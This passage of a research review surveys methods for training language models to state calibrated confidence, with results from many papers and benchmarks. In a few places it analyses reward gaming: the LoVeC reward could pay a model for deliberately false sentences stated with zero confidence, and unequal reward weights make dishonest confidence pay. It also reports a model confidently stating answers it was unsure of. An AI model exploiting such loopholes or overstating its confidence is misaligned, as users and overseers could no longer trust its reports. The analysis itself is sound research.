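PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in most of these runs, trains a second network called the critic alongside the model. At each point in a response, the critic predicts how much reward the finished answer will earn, and the algorithm uses this prediction to judge whether the result was better or worse than expected. The critic learns by minimizing the squared error of its predictions. When the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, this amounts to minimizing a Brier score. Wu and colleagues therefore use the critic's prediction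 at the end of the response as a confidence estimate, which requires no extra training.

On BeyondAIME the critic was the best calibrated of all the methods, with an error of 0.06 against 0.18 for stated confidence. Its error was also lower on AIME 2025 (0.04 against 0.08) but higher on AIME 2024 (0.07 against 0.03). On SimpleQA its error was much higher, at 0.67 against 0.46. The model it was judging got only 3.1% of the questions right, so the critic's average estimate may have been as high as 70%.

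The method that was better calibrated on BeyondAIME was worse calibrated on SimpleQA, so good calibration on the training subject did not predict good calibration elsewhere. The critic's ranking ability held up better, with an AUROC on SimpleQA of 0.73, slightly above the 0.70 for stated confidence. Its probabilities were too high, but they still tended to be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. These results come from only one pair of models and one unfamiliar test set, though, and the two models gave different answers to the questions.

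### Learning confidence for each step from the final answer

A maths solution can go wrong at one step and be sound elsewhere, so it helps readers to know which step to check. The training problems have final answers but no marks for individual steps. Wu and colleagues had the model write its solution as a series of steps, each with a confidence and a short explanation of any doubt. They then combined the step confidences into one number and applied the averaged reward to it, judging the solution only by its final answer.

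They tried two ways of combining the confidences for each step. The first multiplies them, as if the steps were independent and the answer needed all of them to be right. Ten steps at 80% each then give 11% for the whole solution. If the solution is wrong, the model earns nearly the full reward for a wrong answer, even though 80% may be far too high for the faulty steps. The second method takes the lowest confidence of any step. To reach 11% overall, the model must give 11% to at least one step, which pushes it to find the weakest one.

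For the evaluation, GPT-5 judged each step on BeyondAIME, knowing whether the final answer was right.

| Method | Calibration error for steps | AUROC for steps | Calibration error for whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Product | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Minimum | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.22 |

Both methods improved the confidence in individual steps without any step labels. The minimum was better for steps and the product for whole answers. Wu and colleagues attribute the product's weaker results on steps to its independence assumption, since a wrong solution often contains several errors. Frontier models had lower calibration errors on steps, such as 0.13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 89% of its steps were right, so constant high confidence added little calibration error. Its AUROC was 0.72, below the 0.79 of the small model trained with the minimum.

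The critic was not useful for judging individual steps. Its estimate stayed high at the step that caused a contradiction and dropped only when the model ran into the contradiction later. This makes sense because the critic had learned to predict whether the final answer would be right.

The method could in principle help with longer texts, where labelling every claim is expensive, but it needs a final answer that depends on the steps. A biography has no such answer, so training a model to give a confidence for each sentence of factual prose requires another source of feedback. Wu and colleagues tested the step confidences only on maths.

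### A separate network that transfers better

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* also tests transfer from maths to factual questions. Its method, CoCal, uses a four-layer companion network to estimate confidence from the model's internal representations of each answer, while the model itself trains on an ordinary correctness reward. The companion has its own parameters, so its confidence training cannot interfere with the model's maths training. It takes about 15 seconds to train and adds 0.2 milliseconds per answer.

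The experiment used Qwen3-8B and about 40,000 maths problems. The model averaged 31% correct on the five factual question sets. The table shows averages over the five maths sets and the five factual sets. In the version of CoCal shown, the training target is the model's success rate on the question for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer.

| Method | Maths: accuracy | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | Facts: ECE | Facts: AUROC |
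|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 47.3% | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 53.9% | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Same companion, trained only on the finished model | 63.8% | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| CoCal | 63.8% | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 63.8% | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.74 |

RLCR and CoCal were about equally well calibrated on maths, but on factual questions RLCR's ECE was more than three times CoCal's. As with the critic, this difference did not show up in the maths results. CoCal's average confidence was 59% on maths and between 33% and 44% on the three factual sets (SQuAD, WebQuestions and ComplexWebQuestions), so the companion did respond to the change of subject. It lowered its confidence too far on WebQuestions, where it averaged 44% and the model got 57% right.

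Ranking transferred less well. CoCal's AUROC fell from 0.88 on maths to 0.73 on facts. Asking the model each question ten times and counting how often the answers agreed did slightly better, but took ten times as much compute.

RLCR also lost about ten points of maths accuracy compared with ordinary training, a much larger drop than Damani and colleagues or Tan and colleagues found. The figure comes from a rival group's version of RLCR, so it may partly reflect their settings, but RLCR's effect on accuracy does seem to depend on the set-up.

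It's surprising that the companion transferred so well and the critic so badly, since both are separate networks that learned from maths by minimizing squared error. The companion takes as input the internal representations of the model that wrote the answer, whereas the critic is a separate copy of the model with its own representations. The critic's test was also much harder. The model it judged got 3% of SimpleQA right, while accuracy on the companion's five factual sets ranged from 11% to 57%, which leaves less room for overconfidence. Nobody has run both on the same model and questions, so we can't tell how much each difference matters.

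In another test, a version of the companion gave its estimate from the question alone, before the model answered. Its ECE was 0.12 on maths and 0.27 on facts, compared with 0.10 on both for the version that saw the answer. This suggests that much of what carries over from maths to facts is in the answer itself, but the evidence is weak because the two versions also had different training targets.

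CoCal does not make the model better at stating its own confidence. Chatbot users would benefit only if the developer showed them the companion's confidence score, and outsiders can't build a companion for a model whose internals they can't read.

### How well calibrated are frontier models on such questions?

Wu and colleagues tested frontier models from 2025 on SimpleQA. GPT-5 was clearly the best calibrated, with an error of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.84. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an error of 0.20 when it reasoned before answering and 0.32 when it didn't, although its accuracy was about 30% in both cases. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* tested newer models in 2026. The table compares their stated confidence with the confidence implied by how often they gave the same answer over repeated attempts.

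| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of agreement between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Grok 4.20 (without reasoning) | 22.9% | 0.61 | 0.35 |

The scores of 0.10 and 0.52 for OpenAI's models, a year apart, are not directly comparable. GPT-5.4 also scored ten points lower on accuracy than GPT-5, which suggests a difference in settings, such as less reasoning. The framework also counts a response with no readable confidence as 100%, which inflates the error. GPT-5.4's answers varied when it was unsure, so their agreement was a much better guide to correctness than its stated confidence. For Claude Opus 4.6, stated confidence was the better guide, because the model often repeated the same wrong answer but gave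 it a lower confidence.

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the benchmark's questions have errors, far too few to explain gaps this large. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) built a cleaner set of 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*, but they rank models by a score based on correct answers, not on stated confidence.

A multiple-choice test ranks two of the models in a similar order. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 private questions on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier score, 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Guessing at random with 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the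 models did worse. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort and about 0.12 with more, another sign that reasoning settings affect calibration.

The available results for more recent models are mostly about when they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard uses difficult factual questions and scores models by how far their right answers outnumber their wrong ones. Declining doesn't affect the score, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident, and the test checks confidence only at that threshold. When the leaderboard launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0. Gemini 4 Carbon now leads with 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has 46 and got 68% of the questions right, so it must have got about 22% wrong.

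Progress has not been steady. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and that its net score was slightly lower. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

The probabilities stated by a recent OpenAI model still vary little. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on agentic question answering, where a model gathers evidence before it answers. In the standard condition, it gave 123 answers with at least 90% confidence. Its confidence on these averaged 98.5%, but 83% were right. In a harder condition with buried evidence, it gave 118 answers with at least 90% confidence, and 81% were right. It gave only five answers with lower confidence, one of which was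 right. Claude Fable 5 spread its answers over more confidence levels.

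## Kinds of task between which calibration does not carry over

Training on maths improved confidence on factual questions, though by less than on maths. With other pairs of tasks, confidence training on one can make a model worse at the other. In *Confidence is Not Universal*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) divide tasks into two families and report that confidence training transfers within each family but not between them.

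### Reasoning tasks and retrieval tasks

Jang and colleagues found that calibration did not carry over between reasoning tasks and retrieval tasks, in which the model mainly has to find information and copy it. When they trained a model's confidence on reasoning tasks, its calibration often improved on other reasoning tasks, and its accuracy held steady or rose. Training on retrieval tasks improved calibration on other retrieval tasks. Training on one kind of task and testing on the other lowered both calibration and accuracy. The abstract gives no numbers and doesn't name the models or benchmarks, so the size of these drops is unclear.

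Most of the same researchers had already seen transfer between reasoning tasks in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025). They taught a model to state its confidence on school maths problems (GSM8K), and both calibration and accuracy improved, including on competition maths and on ARC-Challenge, a reasoning test the model had not trained on. Although the training examples contained no self-checking, the model began to write longer answers in which it checked its work when its confidence was low, and shorter ones when it was high. This self-checking might be why accuracy can rise across reasoning tasks. A maths problem contains everything needed to check the solution, but rereading the wrong document doesn't reveal that a better one exists.

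Jang and colleagues argue that confidence means something different in each family. In a maths problem that states all the numbers, only the reasoning can go wrong, whereas in a copying task the main risk is picking the wrong passage. Some tasks carry both risks. Suppose a model has to find two dates in forty pages of company reports and work out how many days passed between a merger announcement and the chief executive's resignation. It could be 95% sure of the subtraction but only 60% sure that it has the right dates. If those two chances are independent, its answer has a 57% chance of being right. Jang and colleagues therefore split confidence into doubt about the reasoning and doubt about locating the evidence. With this split, ordinary supervised fine-tuning was enough to make confidence training transfer between the families.

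Work on research agents, which search for material before they answer, also provides evidence that confidence in the material found differs from confidence in the answer. *DualStake* (2026) compares the two in four versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, none trained for calibration, on eight question sets. Confidence in the material better predicted whether the answer was right. It also seemed to shape the model's later confidence in its answer, since altering the model's internal state where it stated its confidence in the material had a much larger effect than altering it at the end of the answer.

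By contrast, RLCR training on document questions lowered ECE and raised AUROC on maths. One possible reason is the training method. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) cites research showing that reinforcement learning preserves a model's abilities in other domains better than supervised fine-tuning does. The rerun of RLCR on Qwen3-8B fits this explanation, because its supervised stage alone made the model worse at ranking answers to unfamiliar questions. Another possible reason is that HotpotQA involves more than copying, since the model must combine two facts and Damani and colleagues had removed some of the evidence.

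Tasks are also hard to sort into families. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) treats MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, as factual retrieval, although the model has to remember the facts without documents to search. The paper measures confidence by the probabilities a model gives to its own words. ECE was much higher on GSM8K and GPQA, which take several steps of reasoning, than on MMLU. But the maths-trained models in earlier experiments were better calibrated on maths than on facts, so neither kind of task is always harder to calibrate.

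### Confidence learned from code

Programming problems offer another test of the reasoning family, because they require reasoning and a test suite can check the solutions. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 9,500 programming problems and tested it on maths, then trained a separate copy on 9,500 maths problems and tested it on code.

The CREDO method adds two special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low, instead of asking the model to write a number. The model's confidence is the probability of the "high" token divided by the sum of the two tokens' probabilities. If these are 0.6 for "high" and 0.2 for "low", its confidence is 75%. This value changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so training can push it directly towards a target. The target is halfway between the answer's own result (1 or 0) and the model's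 success rate over eight attempts at the problem.

The table shows ECE for CREDO and three other methods. DCPO is a method that rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately.

| Method | Maths, trained on maths | Maths, trained on code | Code, trained on code | Code, trained on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Correctness reward only | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
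| DCPO | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| CREDO | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Calibration carried over almost completely from code to maths, but less well from maths to code. The RLCR model trained on code had nearly the same ECE on maths as the one trained on maths. The RLCR model trained on maths had three times the ECE on code of the one trained on code, though it was still better calibrated than before training. The DCPO model trained on maths was no better calibrated on code than one trained only for correctness, so transfer also depends on the training method.

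Confidence ranking transferred well between maths and code in both directions. RLCR models trained on code had an AUROC of 0.82 on maths, and those trained on maths had 0.79 on code, both within 0.03 of RLCR models trained on the tested subject. Models trained only for correctness scored 0.73 and 0.72 in the same transfer tests. After training on code, RLCR models were less accurate on maths than correctness-only models, with 51.5% of answers right against 56.4%.

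Code may have been the better training subject because the model failed at it more often. The RLCR model trained on maths got 82% of new problems from its training collection right, and the one trained on code got 45%. The code-trained model therefore probably produced far more wrong answers during training. The results on separate test sets fit this explanation. The maths-trained model had an ECE of 0.05 on HumanEval+, a set of programming exercises where it got 86% right. On the other three code sets, it got 37% to 40% right and its ECE was between 0.27 and 0.31. The code-trained model was also poorly calibrated on the hardest sets. Its ECE was 0.03 on maths problems it solved 70% of the time, and 0.33 on the 2026 AIME, where it solved 21%.

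Code and maths both require reasoning, so these results are consistent with Jang and colleagues' claim that confidence transfers between reasoning tasks. Fan and colleagues did not test the code-trained models on factual questions or any open-ended task. They suggest open-ended tasks as a next step, because CREDO can train towards a graded score as well as a right-or-wrong mark.

### Transfer that works in one direction

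Wang, Ma and Liu, again using RLCR's reward, found that calibration transferred in only one direction between two sets of short-answer questions. Training on HotpotQA improved calibration on MedCaseReasoning, which asks for a diagnosis from a clinical case report, but training on MedCaseReasoning did not improve calibration on HotpotQA. They suggest that the two sets require reasoning of different complexity.

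The overall success rate does not easily explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B-Instruct got 30% of the test questions right on both sets before training. However, the researchers kept only the 644 test cases that GPT-5 could solve, so the cases used in training may have been harder. The result is also weak evidence about retrieval, because the model had to answer the HotpotQA questions from memory, without documents.

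In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with RLCR on medical exam questions (MedQA), then tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and on MedXpertQA, a much harder medical exam.

| Test set | Accuracy after training | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 79% | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| MMLU-Pro | 71% | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
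| MedXpertQA | 21% | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Calibration remained very poor on the harder medical questions. The model answered 21% correctly with an ECE of 0.69, so its average confidence may have been as high as 90%, and its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU-Pro, where the model's accuracy was closer to its accuracy on MedQA, ECE improved but AUROC fell. Damani and colleagues saw AUROC rise on unfamiliar questions, but their models started close to 0.5 and had little ranking ability to lose. A model trained to give its two best guesses, with a confidence for each, reached an AUROC of 0.80 on MMLU-Pro.

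Difficulty also matters when a developer leaves the model unchanged and corrects its confidence afterwards. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested such corrections on five small open models, using three sets of arithmetic word problems. Each correction started from a raw confidence, based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words, and replaced it with the success rate seen at that level on a set of marked answers. As few as 50 marked answers were often enough. The corrections generally lowered calibration error on the set that supplied the marked answers, but between two sets they often carried over in only one direction.

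Calibration can transfer worse from hard problems to easy ones than from easy to hard. Suppose a model has a raw confidence of 95% in every answer and gets 90% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones right. A correction fitted to the easy problems lowers the confidence to 90%, which narrows the gap between confidence and success rate on hard problems from 55 points to 50. A correction fitted to the hard problems lowers the confidence to 40%, which widens the gap on easy problems from 5 points to 50.

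A correction could also shift confidence in the opposite direction. Moore found that models are underconfident on the easiest tasks, so a correction fitted to those tasks would raise confidence and worsen calibration on hard ones. Ma and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on the pair of models and datasets.

Training the model itself is different, because the model can read the question, whereas a correction of this kind uses only the raw confidence. The model trained on code, where it mostly failed, was well calibrated on maths problems that it mostly solved, so it had not just learned to lower its confidence everywhere. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* reports that even models with similar accuracy often differ greatly in calibration, depending on whether their ability comes from, for example, memory or supplied evidence.

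A way of asking for confidence can also improve calibration on one kind of task and worsen it on another. Wang, Ma and Liu asked models to list several possible answers, including "None of the above", with probabilities that add up to 100%. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, this lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.65 to 0.32, compared with asking for one answer and one confidence. On olympiad problems it raised ECE from 0.24 to 0.31 and lowered accuracy from 73% to 67%. Their explanation is that a model can easily think of several candidates for, say, a singer's first album, but a step-by-step calculation usually leads to only one answer. RLCR training on 2,359 maths problems raised accuracy to 74% and lowered ECE to 0.21.

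### Search tools and code tools

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model works as an agent with tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, the effect on its confidence depends on the tool. The study tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without tools, with a prompt telling it to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning on tool use. It compared the model's average confidence across these settings using only the questions the model got wrong in all three, so that a change could not come from a different mix of questions.

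| Tool and test set | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy after training with it | Confidence in wrong answers: no tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: Natural Questions (NQ) | 15.5% | 43.1% | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Search: HotpotQA | 18.7% | 27.4% | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code: AIME 2024 | 12.2% | 18.2% | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Code: AIME 2025 | 15.7% | 19.8% | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
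| Code: MATH-500 | 63.4% | 77.0% | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers and code made it less confident in them, even though both tools improved accuracy after training. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. When a program crashes or prints a result that contradicts the model's reasoning, the model has evidence of an error, and rerunning the program normally gives the same result. A search returns passages whether or not they answer the question. If a model looks up a town's population and gets a page about another town with the same name, nothing on the page reveals the mix-up, and the passage may even make the wrong answer look well supported.

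Running code is not a complete check, because a program that solves the wrong equation can run without errors. After training, the model's confidence in its wrong maths answers still averaged between 87% and 89%. The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the task, because the model used search only for factual questions and code only for maths. When merely prompted to use code, the model became less accurate on all three maths sets, falling from 63% to 49% on MATH-500, for example. Some of the drop in its confidence may therefore come from trouble using the tool.

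Xuan and colleagues then used calibration rewards to train agents that searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to answer questions from NQ and HotpotQA. They tested three small models on those datasets' separate validation sets and on the obscure factual questions of SimpleQA Verified. The rewards lowered ECE by up to 68% and raised AUROC by up to 17%. The agents also stayed better calibrated when they searched the live web, which is noisier than the Wikipedia copy. Calibration learned on one search task therefore carried over to others, which is consistent with Jang and colleagues' task families.

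The reward that worked best gives a right answer at least 1 point, however low its stated confidence, and a wrong answer at most 0. It has separate weights for confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong ones. With both weights set to 1, it is the RLCR reward plus an extra point for a right answer. Unequal weights can make honest reporting a losing strategy. If the weight for right answers is β₁ and the weight for wrong ones is β₂, a model with a true chance p of being right maximizes its reward by stating

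q = pβ₁ / [pβ₁ + (1 − p)β₂].

The best confidence for a model to state equals p, its chance of being right, only if the weights β₁ and β₂ are equal. If β₁ is twice β₂, a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 67%.

The abstract of *The Confidence Dichotomy* also mentions generalization to maths. In the introduction, Xuan and colleagues claim only that the training framework is effective for maths with tools, which suggests that they trained a separate maths agent. If so, the result shows that the method works for both search and maths, but not that confidence learned from search transfers to maths.

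### Estimating confidence from an agent's whole run

An agent can make a mistake early on and then carry out every later step smoothly, so its confidence at the end can be misleading. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) estimates an agent's chance of success from the probabilities it gave to its own words at every step. The method summarizes these in 48 numbers, such as how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step and how many steps the agent took. It then uses logistic regression to calculate the estimate from these numbers.

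The study tested agents on eight benchmarks covering factual questions, difficult reasoning, and planning with tools. The table compares the agents' stated confidence with the better of two versions of the method on three of them. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of very hard academic questions.

| Benchmark | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of the method | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of the method |
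|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| HLE | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On HLE, ECE fell by a factor of about 20 while AUROC hardly changed, so most of the improvement must have come from learning how rarely the agents succeed on HLE. Knowing that success rate helps on similar questions, but it is what changes most between tasks. Temperature scaling, a common correction, left ECE on HLE at 0.44, probably because it can lower confidence towards 50% but never below it, and agents get most HLE questions wrong.

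Zhang and colleagues report that their estimator improves calibration on other benchmarks without retraining. They also trained a general version on a mix of benchmarks that excluded GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tools. On GAIA, it had the lowest ECE of the methods they compared. This transfer applies to a separate estimator, which needs access to the agent's word probabilities and leaves the agent's own stated confidence unchanged.

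Zhang and colleagues describe GAIA's scenarios as open-ended, but they label every run a success or a failure in both training and testing. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to assign the labels and found that it agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample.

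## Stating confidence sentence by sentence in long factual text

A biography or encyclopedia entry has no final result to mark as right or wrong, as a maths solution or an agent's run does, but its individual claims can be true or false. Researchers have therefore trained models to express confidence within the text, using feedback from readers or fact-checkers.

### Rewarding a paragraph for what its reader predicts

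Band and colleagues at Stanford defined text as calibrated if readers can use it to make calibrated predictions, and in 2024 they built an early method on that definition. In the first of two training stages, Llama 2 7B, an open model, wrote several paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model merged them into one. If nine drafts in ten attributed a song to the same band, the merged paragraph named that band with 90% confidence. Training Llama on these merged paragraphs taught it to write phrases such as "I estimate a 75% chance".

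The second stage used reinforcement learning on trivia questions from TriviaQA. Another model turned each question into a writing task, such as a paragraph about the classic book in which a boy hides in a barrel of apples. Llama wrote the paragraph, and a simulated reader read it with the original question and gave a probability to each possible answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability on the right answer. If the paragraph led the reader to put 75% on *Treasure Island*, the reward was ln(0.75) = −0.29, and at 15% it would be −1.90. Failing deliberately lowers the reward, because a paragraph that names no plausible answer leaves the reader with almost no probability on the right one.

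Band and colleagues compared their calibrated model with one trained only to include the right answer. For the question sets, accuracy is how often the reader's top answer was right, and expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the reader's probabilities for those answers were from their actual accuracy. For biographies, both figures refer to the individual claims in paragraphs about 500 people. The calibrated model had not been trained to write biographies.

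| Test | Accuracy, trained for correctness | ECE | Accuracy, trained for calibration | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions held out from training) | 63.3% | 0.37 | 64.7% | 0.11 |
| Jeopardy (quiz show) | 64.1% | 0.36 | 65.7% | 0.09 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 56.1% | 0.44 | 56.9% | 0.21 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 38.0% | 0.62 | 38.9% | 0.34 |
| Biographies | 39.9% | 0.60 | 46.8% | 0.27 |

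The correctness-trained model is a weak baseline because its ECE equals its error rate in every row, as it would for a model that never expresses doubt. A stronger baseline is the original Llama model prompted with eight hedged example paragraphs. Its ECE was 0.26 on TriviaQA, 0.32 on SciQ and 0.48 on BioASQ, so training still helped on unfamiliar subjects. On TriviaQA, human readers got nearly the same result as the simulated one, with an ECE of 0.12.

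Calibration got worse as the questions got harder. For the calibrated model, the upper limit on average confidence (accuracy plus ECE) is between 73% and 78% in all five rows, while accuracy ranges from 39% to 66%. This is consistent with the model having learned an average confidence suited to trivia and hardly lowering it on harder subjects. It learned more than an average, though, since its confidences on TriviaQA varied widely and matched the success rate throughout.

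A well-worded hedge can also mislead. In its biography of Rory Byrne, a Formula One designer born in South Africa, the calibrated model wrote that it was uncertain whether he came from Ireland or Scotland.

### A confidence score for every sentence

*LoVeC*, published in May 2025 by researchers at Cambridge, replaces hedges in the text with a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. Software can read these scores directly. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the training set WildHallu, which consists of people, places and things that users had asked chatbots about.

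The method needs a factuality rating for each sentence. GPT-4o rated sentences from 0 (entirely false) to 10 (every detail correct), using Wikipedia pages or search results on the topic. On 312 sentences, its ratings correlated at 0.88 with the average of two human annotators, whose ratings correlated at 0.91 with each other. GPT-4o would have been too expensive to call throughout reinforcement learning, so a frozen copy of the original Llama model rated the sentences during that stage.

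The ratings measure how much of a sentence is right, so a confidence of 7 can mean a probable minor error as well as a 70% chance that everything is correct. With the rating f and the confidence c both divided by 10, the core of the reward is

f ln(c) + (1 − f) ln(1 − c),

which is highest when c equals f. For a sentence rated 8, the model gets −0.50 for a confidence of 8, −0.59 for 6 and −2.8 for 10. On WildHallu, this reward gave a calibration error of 0.03, against 0.09 for a squared difference and 0.11 for an absolute difference.

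The reward code rescales this core so that a perfect match earns 31.6 points, then adds up to 1.5 points for a true sentence. That bonus is too small to rule out deliberate failure. Suppose each sentence is either wholly true or wholly false. A false sentence with confidence 0 earns 31.6 points, while a sentence with an 80% chance of being true earns at most 29.5 on average. An honest sentence earns more only if it has more than about a 95% chance of being true. The trained model did not exploit this, since its answers stayed at about 130 words and their average factuality went from 0.72 to 0.73. The short training run may have helped, as may a training term that keeps the model close to its original version.

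*LoVeC* tests confidence in two modes. In the first, the model writes its own answer and scores each sentence as it goes. In the second, it scores the sentences of a fixed text one after another, so methods can be compared fairly on the same sentences. The table gives results for the second mode. "Ranking" is the correlation between the order of the confidences and that of the ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. LUQ, the sampling method, generates several answers and measures how much they agree.

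| Source of confidence | WildHallu: error | WildHallu: ranking | Biographies: error | Biographies: ranking | PopQA: error | PopQA: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Sampling (LUQ) | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Supervised training | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.63 |

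The prompted model's low error on WildHallu is probably luck, since its confidences had almost no relation to which sentences were true. Reinforcement learning ranked sentences about as well as sampling did, in roughly a twentieth of the running time, and its confidences were much closer to the ratings.

Confidence learned on WildHallu carried over well to biographies and to PopQA, a set covering people, cities, films and companies. It carried over less well in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, whose error rose from 0.06 on WildHallu to 0.11 on biographies and 0.18 on PopQA. The prompts in all three sets call for a factual paragraph about a named subject, so this is transfer between topics more than between kinds of writing.

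The researchers also tested transfer to short answers on TriviaQA. The model trained by reinforcement learning had an ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.69. Rewarding Doubt, the method of Bani-Harouni and colleagues, had an ECE of 0.02 and an AUROC of 0.86 with the same starting model, but it trained on 174,000 TriviaQA examples, while *LoVeC* trained on about 5,600 paragraph tasks. The model with supervised training alone also had an ECE of 0.02, but its AUROC was 0.56. Its average confidence was suitable, but its scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

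In one published example, the model described *Daubert*, a US Supreme Court case on scientific evidence, and expressed doubt about one false claim but was fairly confident in another. It gave a confidence of 5 to the false claim that all states had to adopt the ruling's standard, but 8 to the claim, also false, that the ruling handed the evaluation of experts to a panel of scientific advisers. Three sentences later, it correctly described the trial judge as the gatekeeper, with a confidence of 10.

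### When training for accuracy flattens confidence

Developers want a model to make fewer false claims as well as flag them. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) found that a single reward for both goals works badly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason about a question, list its claims with a confidence for each, and then write an answer from the claims above a chosen confidence threshold.

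When the reward combined the number of true claims with a Brier term, accuracy on one set of factual questions rose from 78% to 84%, but about 95% of the stated confidences ended up above 0.9. AUROC barely moved, from 0.61 to 0.62. Liu and Wang give two reasons for this. As accuracy improves, most claims are true, so stating high confidence for every claim usually scores well. The algorithm also compares whole responses that contain different claims, so differences in reward depend mostly on which claims each response includes and little on how well its confidences fit.

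To solve this, they first trained confidence on pairs of responses with the same claims but different confidences. A second stage then rewarded true claims but left the confidence text out of the update. This raised AUROC to 0.67, with accuracy still at 84%. On biographies, accuracy rose from 46% to 66%, but confidence did not improve. AUROC was 0.68 after training, compared with 0.69 for a confidence based on the original model's word probabilities, and ECE rose from 0.12 to 0.19.

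*LoVeC* got good rankings from the kind of reinforcement learning that failed for Liu and Wang. Its reward was almost entirely about confidence, but that may not explain the difference, because Liu and Wang's AUROC stayed at 0.60 even when they rewarded calibration alone. The two studies used different data and checkers, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

### Being faithful to one's own doubts

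Every method described so far compares stated confidence with the truth. Researchers can also compare it with the model's own uncertainty, which they usually estimate by asking the same question many times and measuring how consistent the answers are. Stated confidence that matches this uncertainty is called faithful.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about where minor painters were born. Asked again, it repeats each answer nine times out of ten, but only 40 of the 100 answers are right. Stating 90% confidence in each answer would faithfully reflect the model's consistency but be badly calibrated, while stating 40% would be calibrated but not reflect that consistency. Stated confidence can be both faithful and calibrated only when the model's consistency matches its success rate, and a model that has learned a common misconception can give the same wrong answer very consistently.

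In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues at Yale and Google trained models for faithfulness. As in *LoVeC*, the model gives a confidence for each sentence. The reward depends mainly on how well this confidence matches the consistency estimate, and less on correctness, ordinary calibration and format.

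The new element is a self-assessment, in which the model predicts after each response what share of its confidences were faithful. If the true share is 0.8 and the model predicts 0.9, its self-assessment score is 1 − (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.99. If it predicts 0.2, the score is 0.64. For responses with above-average faithfulness, training multiplies the push towards the response by one plus this score (1.99 or 1.64 in these cases), so the model learns more from those it judged accurately.

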